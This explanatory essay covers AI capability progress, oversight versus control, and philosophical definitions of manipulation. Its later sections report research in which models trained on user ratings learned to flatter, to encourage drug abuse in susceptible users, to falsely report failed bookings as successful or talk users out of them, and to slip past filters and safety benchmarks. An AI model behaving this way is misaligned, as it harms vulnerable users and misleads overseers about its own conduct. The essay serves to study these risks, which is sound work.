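# Trade-offs between AI capability progress, institutional oversight and constraints on user interaction

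## The three aims and how they differ

AI chat assistants are programs that reply to people in ordinary language and increasingly do tasks for them, such as searching the web, reading a calendar or filling in a form. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If each user is a separate person, roughly one in seven people uses ChatGPT every week, and a change in its tone can reach all of them within days.

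Developers and governments have three aims for AI products: to make them more capable, to have institutions that can inspect and correct them, and to limit how they interact with users. Each aim has its own specialists, but their vocabularies overlap in confusing ways, so the terms need careful definition.

### Definitions

*Capability progress* is growth in what AI systems can do, through larger training runs, better methods or better tools. For example, last year's assistant could explain a tax form, and this year's can fill it in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can finish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest results, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing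 the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks of about one work week and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

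Naam disputes this picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that OpenAI's records of real work inside the company show task length growing far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. The two findings are compatible because benchmark tasks, unlike much office work, have checkable answers, but neither measures how persuasive a system is.

*Institutional oversight* means that bodies with authority over AI developers and systems inspect them, set rules for them and correct them. The body may be part of the company, like a safety board that can stop a release, or outside it, like a regulator who asks for test records after repeated complaints. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, presents European food inspection as a model. In that system, the law defines what counts as safe, businesses must keep documented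 procedures, and national authorities take samples.

The word "authority" matters in this definition. METR inspected Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information in the published report. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The inspection was probably valuable, but METR could not order Anthropic to make corrections.

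An *interface constraint* limits how a system may interact with a user. It can govern how long replies run, what the system remembers, whether it may flatter, how human it may seem, and how it may advertise. A common example is a pop-up that suggests a break after an hour of chat. Such a limit may serve to keep people thinking for themselves or to guard against manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about a choice.

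The nearest idea in published research is "turn-level design friction". *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) uses the phrase for deliberate obstacles within a single exchange with a chatbot. The concept differs from interface constraint in that it excludes anything that works across conversations, such as a limit on memory, and includes demands on the user, such as a minimum length for a question.

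### How developers build a chat product

A developer begins with general training, repeatedly adjusting a network to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is poor at conversation, and may respond to a question by writing more questions. Much of what people mean by "a bigger model" happens at this stage, so capability progress affects it most directly, though later stages also add to capability.

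Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some of which people wrote for the purpose, according to the company's description, which Willison quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from paid raters, a program that checks a sum, or the public. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give to ChatGPT's replies. The choice of signal determines much of how the assistant treats people, including its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user beyond what the facts support.

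The developer can change the software around a trained model without retraining the model. System instructions are text placed before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, with directions on tone and what to refuse. Memory is a store of notes from earlier chats. The software inserts the relevant notes into a new chat, so the assistant appears to remember. Screen design covers everything else the user sees, including buttons, notifications and ad placement.

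Many interface constraints belong to this outer software. Chen and Gero built six chat interfaces around OpenAI's GPT-4o without retraining it. One allowed a single sentence per turn. Another hid the reply and uncovered it for 15 seconds at a time, and a third rejected any question under 20 words and capped the answer at about half the question's length. A timer or word count can't detect flattery, so the developer has to put a limit on it into the system instructions or the reward signal, where it competes with everything else that training rewards.

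Institutional oversight can cover every layer of an AI system, but it doesn't build any of them. An inspector can ask which texts were used in general training, where the reward signal came from, what the system instructions contain, and how many users dismissed the break reminder without reading it.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech and which it finds are also confused in regulation and the management literature. Control uses technical or managerial means before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what a system has done or works at the level of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a speed limiter in a lorry is a form of control,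 while an inspector who checks the lorry's speed records and issues a fine is carrying out oversight.

Some oversight is meant to prevent harm. For example, testers may attack a model before release to find its faults (red-teaming), or an alarm may alert a human to odd behaviour. But finding a fault doesn't prevent harm until someone changes the system, so Manheim and Homewood hold that preventative oversight ultimately requires control.

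According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 25 April that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that its main reward signal had been holding flattery in check until changes that included a new signal from users' ratings weakened this control. Oversight inside the company partly worked, in that expert testers reported something wrong with the model's behaviour, but the update went out anyway. The withdrawal was remedial oversight, which repairs a failure after it reaches users.

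Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, instead treat control as part of oversight. Drawing on fieldwork about AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, they list its other components as knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, and timely intervention. They also have a different overseer in mind, the individual user, whom companies tend to treat as the safety mechanism without providing the means to supervise.

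The disagreement is mostly about words. Passi and Singh object that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. Manheim and Homewood would agree, since they make understanding a condition of any meaningful oversight. Manheim and Homewood's stricter vocabulary is useful for chat products because it can describe a company that has thorough audits but no working limit on what its assistant does to people.

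### An invented assistant

Juniper is a hypothetical AI assistant with thirty million weekly users. It has a free version with advertising and an ad-free paid version, and it remembers past conversations. Over one year, its maker does six things.

| What Juniper's maker does | Aim | Oversight or control |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the model with a larger one | Capability progress | Neither |
| Has an outside firm audit the new model before release | Institutional oversight | Oversight, preventative |
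| Sends a regulator an incident report after Juniper encourages a user to stop taking medicine | Institutional oversight | Oversight, after the fact |
| Shows a break reminder after an hour of chat | Interface constraint | Control |
| Deletes Juniper's notes on a user after 30 days | Interface constraint | Control |
| Labels paid recommendations as advertisements | Interface constraint | Control, of a weak sort |

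The audit belongs in the table only if somebody can act on its findings. If Juniper's maker is free to ignore them, it has only paid for an inspection. The incident report comes too late to help the user who stopped the medicine. It is useful because it may lead to a repair and warn other companies, which is a large part of what Manheim and Homewood expect from such reports. The advertisement label only keeps users from mistaking a paid sentence for Juniper's ordinary advice, and does not remove the advertisement.

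On the thirty-first day, the memory limit leaves Juniper with no record that this user is allergic to nuts, so its dinner suggestions get worse. A constraint can therefore make a product less helpful even when the underlying model is as capable as before.

### Hard cases

Suppose a legislature orders every chat company to show a break reminder. The order is institutional oversight and the reminder is an interface constraint. Oversight refers to who decides, and interface constraint refers to what the user encounters, so one measure can involve both. If Juniper's designers had added the reminder on their own, it would be the same constraint without a legislature requiring it.

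A refusal rule that a developer trains into a model is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood count it as control. A model post-trained on human ratings may still be able to give a forbidden answer but not give it, and a user who retrains the model to undo the rule has got around a control, which doesn't mean the control never existed. Whether the rule is also an interface constraint depends on what it forbids. A rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent limits what information anyone can get, and would make as much sense for a search engine. But if the rule stops the assistant from telling a lonely user that it loves her, it limits how the system deals with a person, so it belongs among the interface constraints even though users can't see it on the screen.

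An age check decides who may use Juniper. It resembles the frictions that Chen and Gero group under "restricting access", which delay or withhold something the user would otherwise get at once. Those frictions operate during a conversation, though, while the age check comes before it. If the check only turns people away, it doesn't change how Juniper talks to those it admits. If it sorts users by age, so that a fifteen-year-old gets shorter sessions and no romantic role-play, it switches interface constraints on for some users and off for others. Either way, it is control because it acts in advance.

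Staged releases are common, and OpenAI's "dots" are a recent one. A dot is an agent that acts without waiting for a prompt, for instance by flagging changes in its user's email and calendar. OpenAI introduced dots in September 2026 for its Pro plan and some business plans. In December it opened them to the cheaper Plus plan, and to Pro and business customers in Europe who had not had them before, as Mediasat reports. Releasing a product this way slows the spread of a capability and leaves the system's manner towards its users alone, so it is not an interface constraint. It amounts to oversight if somebody studies the first stage and has the power to hold back the second. Otherwise it is a sales schedule, and an outsider would have trouble telling which. (Dots also come with a plain control: the user has to confirm every payment.)

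### Two questions

Distinguishing the three aims lets us ask whether a developer can pursue them all at once. Juniper's memory limit suggests some conflict. So does Chen and Gero's experiment, in which 24 people did short writing tasks. All six frictions increased the workload and the time the tasks took, but they also strengthened the writers' feeling that the text was their own. Passi and Singh see a related tension in agents, which lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. Audits have to keep up with improving models, which Manheim and Homewood call a treadmill effect. These drawbacks do not by themselves show that the aims are incompatible.

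Good oversight might make interface constraints unnecessary. A regulator with full access and real powers could find a manipulative product and order its maker to fix it, without any legislation on memory or reply length. But a system might also pass its audits and still manipulate people at scale, in which case the constraints would still be needed. The outcome depends largely on whether the regulator can detect manipulation. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of any oversight. Belli points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot's conversations, so an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate them. Even with the transcripts, the auditor would need a definition of manipulation precise enough to apply to them.

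## What counts as manipulation

An auditor searching Juniper's transcripts for influence that bypasses or weakens a user's reasoning would have to decide what "bypasses" means. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that a literal reading covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, both of which probably work far less well than people imagine. It would exclude nagging and guilt trips, because their victims keep reasoning throughout. A loose reading that counts any non-rational influence would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview, since one good suit gives an employer almost no information about the candidate. Philosophers have therefore proposed more specific definitions, and AI researchers often draw on three of them.

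### Three definitions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. For example, a shop might use a customer's records to find the hour when she buys on impulse, and show her an advert then. She sees the advert but can't tell why it came at that time.

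Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. His tactic is obvious, yet it seems manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject such examples. They argue that someone who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other fact, so she has either acted on a bad reason or been coerced by pressure she couldn't resist.

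Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on the victim's alertness. If a car buyer notices that the salesman is playing on his pride, then by this definition no manipulation took place, even though the salesman's behavior is the same either way. Klenk fears that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining companies. Susser and his co-authors can avoid most of this objection by judging practices by their likely effects on people, and calling people "manipulated" only if they fall for them. This does not resolve the case of Janice, whose father seems to have done more than offer her a bad reason.

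Robert Noggle's account focuses on the state manipulation puts a person in. Werner considers it the most significant attempt to clarify the concept in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. On this account, Janice's father manipulates her if the guilt he causes is out of proportion to anything she has done.

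Noggle's account has more trouble with a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent who gives in may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover such pressure, arguing that it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. But a parent might sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and then giving in would not be a mistake. Noggle's followers also disagree about whether to judge mistakes by the influencer's standards or by objective ones. The influencer's standards are difficult to apply to chatbots, since nobody can easily establish what a language model regards as a false belief or a bad reason.

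Under Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. He first called this "careless influence", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) he prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care. One of his examples, taken from Moti Gorin, is a politician who uses sound arguments only because she expects them to win votes. Another is YouTube's system for choosing the next video, which pursues its goal regardless of whether the user has a reason to watch.

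By this definition, a father who gets his toddler into a coat by singing a silly song is manipulating her, because he chose the song for its effect. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate young children and thinks this is often permissible, since he uses the word without moral judgement. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. His position is consistent, but an auditor who adopted his definition would have to sort through many harmless replies. Klenk says the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative remains a problem.

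### Persuasion, deception, coercion, nudges and sycophancy

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that subverts the person's reasoning. Rational persuasion relies on open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Both can produce the same change of mind, so researchers who measure only the change cannot tell which one caused it.

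Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, and so does *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). A person can also manipulate someone by saying only true things. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes.

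Coercion leaves the victim with only one acceptable option, as when a robber demands a wallet at gunpoint. The victim reasons soundly in handing it over. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Janice doesn't fit either description well, because she could still have gone to New York.

A nudge arranges options to steer a choice while leaving all of them open. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can mention its 90% survival rate and not its 10% death rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to phrase the figure somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle anyone to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Similarly,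 an AI assistant has to put some option first in a list, but it is still relevant whether its maker chose the order to inform the user or to sell something. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

Sycophancy overlaps with manipulation. An auditor detects sycophancy by comparing the reply with the facts and with what the user wants to hear, but to detect manipulation, the auditor has to ask how the reply affects the user's reasoning, or why the system produced it. An assistant that agrees a dull poem is moving may not be steering the poet towards anything. If the praise makes her trust the assistant's investment advice, or keeps her paying for a subscription she no longer needs, the case for calling it manipulation is much stronger. AI testers don't always separate the two. DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative design that Akbulut and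 colleagues describe, includes sycophancy among its patterns.

### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues examine manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine these into a definition because each axis has problems.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram of a system that recommends posts. At time t, the system shows a post aₜ to a user in state sₜ and gets a reward rₜ, such as a click. If training maximises only rₜ, changing the user's later state does not help the system. If training maximises the sum rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ and so on, the system can increase its reward by choosing a post that moves the user into a state where later clicks come more easily. In general, the incentive exists whenever a causal path runs from the system's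 choice, through the user's state, to the reward. A developer can try to remove the path, or train the system as if its output had no effect on the user.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee manipulation, since a system may have too little data or training to learn that manipulation is rewarded. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system could produce a manipulative message by chance.

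Intent is meant to distinguish such flukes from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends something if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One formal version, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, has three conditions: the system performed the action, it had alternatives, and the action was at least as good as any other according to the system's own picture of the world and its goals. Language models don't have a readable picture of the world, so the third condition is hard to check. Watching whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over someone may be a more practical test.

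Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, agreeing with Susser and disagreeing with Klenk. Covertness is hard to measure because people may misunderstand how the system works, and they tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether it influenced them in a particular way. It is also unclear what they would have to be unaware of. A user might know that she is talking to a program, but not how its maker trained it or that an advertiser paid for part of the answer.

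Judging whether a recommender has harmed a user requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The user's earlier opinions are a poor baseline, because people change anyway and a good news service ought to change some beliefs. "Life without the recommender" is also hard to define, since it could mean a feed in date order, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by calling all intentional influence manipulative. Under that definition, a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn more would be manipulating them, even if they had asked it to do so.

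### Systems without intentions

Suppose Juniper's software tests hundreds of notifications and keeps whichever wording brings the most people back. After a month, the remaining message is one that makes users feel guilty. Nobody at the company chose to use guilt, and the software may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several possible responses. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, that this isn't manipulation, or that it is manipulation only in a looser sense. We could also blame the designer for not taking care.

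Even between people, manipulation may not require conscious intent. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them although she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get one's way while being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are stricter and count a hidden influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it.

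Klenk judges manipulation by a design's function rather than the intention behind it. A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel functions to lock customers in, whatever its designers had in mind. This seems the best approach for an auditor, because the company's test results and reward signals should contain evidence of what a wording is for, whereas evidence of a program's state of mind may not exist anywhere. The approach also leaves the question of blame open, and Carroll and colleagues insist that talking about a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

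### Process harm and outcome harm

Even a failed attempt at manipulation may wrong the person it was aimed at. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm", the harm of trying to subvert someone's reasoning. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. An AI system that frightens a user into buying a useless supplement causes both harms, but if the user ignores the message, it causes only process harm. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, and bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

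The distinction gives researchers two things to measure. Process harm corresponds to propensity, which Akbulut and colleagues estimate by counting how often a model's replies contain manipulative cues, meaning identifiable manipulative behaviours. This approach builds on a 2024 classification of AI manipulation by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. Outcome harm corresponds to efficacy, which Akbulut and colleagues estimate from changes in what people believe and do. They call this measure persuasive efficacy because a change of mind might come from the good arguments in a conversation as much as from the manipulative ones.

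Cues are useful because a developer can look for them before release, before anyone is harmed. But the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and appropriate in another. If a user tells Juniper that he is about to drive home drunk, a reply that makes him feel guilty may be appropriate. Counting cues would also miss Klenk's politician, whose speeches contain only good arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, though other considerations may outweigh it. Some philosophers disagree. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people constantly use non-rational means to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward conversations. Sophie Gibert thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If either is correct, a high count of cues would not show that a product harms anyone.

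### Five replies from Juniper

The three definitions give the following verdicts when applied to replies that Juniper might send.

| Juniper's reply | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided facts | Yes, if the user can't tell that the selection is slanted | Yes, if she ends up with a false picture | Depends why Juniper selected them |
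| Flattery the user asked for | No | Only if he believes it | Yes, read strictly |
| A guilt-inducing goodbye | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| An unlabelled paid recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if payment explains it |
| Encouragement to see a doctor | No | No, if the concern is justified | No, if the medical reason explains it |

A user asks whether she should buy a flat, and Juniper lists six true advantages of owning one. Because she asked for advice, she would reasonably assume that Juniper had considered the drawbacks, and on Noggle's account her lopsided picture would be a faulty state. If she had asked only for the case in favour, nothing would be hidden, and she could look up the other side. Whether one-sided answers count as manipulation is disputed because nearly all communication is selective. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, even the comparison group, who never talked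 to the model, read cards that favoured one side, so the experiments can't show how much harm one-sidedness does by itself.

Another user writes, "Tell me my speech is brilliant, I'm on in five minutes." Juniper does, although the speech is mediocre. This is sycophancy by any definition. It also meets Klenk's conditions for manipulation, since the praise is meant to make the user feel confident and reveals no reason for confidence. Yet it doesn't look like manipulation, because he knows what he is getting and wants it. Klenk could reply that this is a permissible sort of manipulation. The harder question is how far the request extends. The user has not meaningfully agreed to Juniper storing a preference for praise in its memory and still applying it three months later, when he asks whether to leave his job to become a professional speaker.

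When a third user says good night, Juniper answers, "Already? I suppose I'll just wait here by myself." This kind of message is familiar from companion apps. If nobody is waiting, the guilt doesn't fit the situation, and the message gives her no reason to stay. The case is difficult only for the hidden-influence account. The appeal to guilt is as open as the one Janice's father made, but the user may mistake it for affection when its purpose is to lengthen sessions. Susser and his co-authors could therefore call it hidden. But on their view, a user who knows all about engagement targets and feels guilty anyway would not be manipulated. That seems wrong, and it is a good reason not to make hiddenness a requirement for manipulation in chat products.

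The fourth user asks for a good pair of running shoes, and Juniper recommends a brand that has paid for the mention. Without a label, the reply would count as manipulation under all three accounts. This holds even if the shoes are excellent, because the user still has a false belief about why Juniper recommended them. In that case, there may be process harm without outcome harm. A label removes the false belief and most of the concealment, so the reply would probably not count as manipulation under the first two accounts, but it might under Klenk's. One of his examples is a woman who sees repeated adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

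The last user mentions a mole that has changed shape, and Juniper urges him to have a doctor look at it this week, explaining that such changes can be a sign of cancer. This is rational persuasion, even with a little urgency, because worry is appropriate here. If Juniper said the risk was twice as high as it is to make sure he went, the reply would be deceptive and therefore manipulative, although the visit might save his life. On Klenk's account, the original advice could also be manipulative if Juniper's maker had trained it to add "see a doctor" to every health answer to avoid lawsuits. The advice would then come from indifference to the user's reasons for going, even when he had very good ones. The two replies could match word for word, and an auditor could tell them apart only by checking the records of how the company trained Juniper.

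## How training for user approval produces manipulation

If Juniper is trained to increase user ratings, and some users give their highest ratings to flattery, the assistant will learn to flatter those users without anyone asking for it. Its maker might truthfully tell an auditor that nobody at the company wanted it to manipulate anyone, but the auditor could still find the cause in the training records.

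### From a thumbs-up to a habit

The company first records conversations and the ratings users give. Ratings are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's AI assistant put a heart on only about 0.1% of its replies. The company therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply is to earn a good rating. The reward model can then score replies that no user has seen.

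During reinforcement learning, the reward model then scores the assistant's replies. Replies to the same message vary by chance. One might be a little warmer and another might leave out an unwelcome fact, and training favours whichever scores highest. The company releases the new version, collects new ratings and repeats the process, so small differences add up over many rounds.

Training for user approval doesn't check why a user approved of a reply. The user may have pressed the thumbs-up because the advice was sound, because it agreed with him, or because he hadn't yet found out that it was wrong. The reward is the same in each case, so training strengthens whatever behavior led to the approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that people often rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and that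 they can't see everything an assistant does on their behalf.

Paid raters have similar weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a particular reply, so training can only produce tricks that work on raters in general. A user, by contrast, reveals a lot about herself during a conversation and then rates it, so training can produce different behaviour towards different people.

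### A worked example

Suppose 2% of Juniper's users are susceptible to flattery. All users rate honest replies at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The susceptible users rate flattery at 0.90, while everyone else finds it irritating and rates it at 0.50. In this hypothetical case, training on user ratings can favour a policy that flatters the susceptible users and is honest with everyone else.

| Juniper's policy | Susceptible 2% | Other 98% | Average rating |
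|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.508 |
| Flatters only the susceptible | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.704 |

Flattering everyone gives an average of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.508, much lower than the average for honesty. Flattering only the susceptible users gives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.704, the highest of the three.

An overall improvement of 0.004 can still affect what a model learns, because training compares replies within a conversation, and susceptible users rate flattery 0.20 higher than honesty. If the susceptible share of users is p, the overall gain from targeting them is 0.20 × p, which shrinks with the group but never becomes a loss. In practice, a very small group might supply too few ratings for training to pick up the pattern.

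Juniper also has to recognise susceptible users. If it can't tell them apart, its only choices are the first two policies, and honesty scores higher. Flattering a susceptible user gains 0.20 and flattering anyone else loses 0.20, so flattery raises the expected reward only when a user is more likely than not to be susceptible. Since just one user in fifty is, Juniper needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A weak model might never find one, but a stronger model with months of stored conversations has a better chance, so capability progress could lead to targeting even if the company never changed its reward signal.

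If 2% of a model's thirty million weekly users are susceptible, that is 600,000 people. When an auditor reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, the probability that none involves a susceptible user is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The auditor would need to read 149 conversations to bring this below 5%. A sample of 100 contains two susceptible users on average, and an auditor who finds two gushing replies among 98 good ones could reasonably attribute them to chance.

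### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether this kind of targeting would emerge. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without requiring raters to compare two replies. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, which also supplied the ratings. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones.

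The researchers built four settings in which they expected problems. In the first, a user tells a chatbot therapist that he badly wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and he rates encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage drug abuse, theft and violence, and gave advice on how to carry them out. In the second, the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

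In the third setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette for the first time. Simulated users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the last setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with any view, however extreme.

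These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about a risky first step. Williams and colleagues saw the same rise in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model.

For their most important test, Williams and colleagues returned to the therapy setting and made only some of the users susceptible. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and the descriptions of the others implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving the rest appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when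 they didn't tell the model that these users were gullible, which addresses the objection that the descriptions had told the model whom it could manipulate.

A model that adapts to each user has the information it needs to manipulate them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalized models but accepts that such a model could select the arguments and emotional appeals that work best on a particular person. It adds that a system might gradually change what the person wants and then appear to serve her wishes.

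### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, which did little even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

The other approach was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that scored each conversation for harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well across all the settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, to hide its own failure. Users are much less likely to notice this than a missing ticket.

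Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the problem. On published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users in training were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Models trained with extra safety examples scored better, so a developer relying on these tests would have concluded that the extra examples had worked, but the models still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

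Checking replies from the training conversations was more effective. A language model judge could recognise open encouragement of drug abuse, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings. An outside inspector would need access to the training conversations to repeat the check.

The researchers also gave the therapy model a private scratchpad to reason in before it replied, which it had not had during its original training. In the scratchpad, the model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. It is hard to infer the model's intentions from these notes, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The notes could also mislead an auditor, since they contain a kind motive for nearly every harmful reply.

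### From simulated users to real ones

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the users would like. It shows how training affects a model when users reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in the setting about risky first steps was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes the exact number of such users less important, because a small minority is enough to produce harmful behaviour.

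The researchers simulated users because repeated releases to real people would have been expensive and, in settings like drug abuse, probably unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Those people were evaluating factual and coding answers, where less was at stake. The simulations also covered only one or two exchanges per conversation. Training became unstable when the researchers tried as many as ten steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulation that builds up over weeks.

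Han and colleagues at Meta ran a large test with the company's users. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant, which differed only in how much weight this "love" score had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and released each version to randomly chosen users. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

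The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. But when the researchers optimised too heavily for the love score, the model began ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often close a conversation with a heart, so a reply that sounds like a farewell attracts hearts whether or not it is useful. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely like being turned down. Han and colleagues say the 28% gain came without loss of helpfulness or safety, but in their offline comparison, helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained for hearts. The lighter version lost only a little helpfulness.

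A cheerful goodbye is far less harmful than encouraging someone to take drugs. But the experiment confirms that the first part of the mechanism works with real ratings, since the model learned an easy way to win approval, and this competed with other goals. It doesn't establish the second part, targeting, because Han and colleagues report average rates of hearts. In the worked example, Juniper's average barely changed when it began to target the susceptible users.

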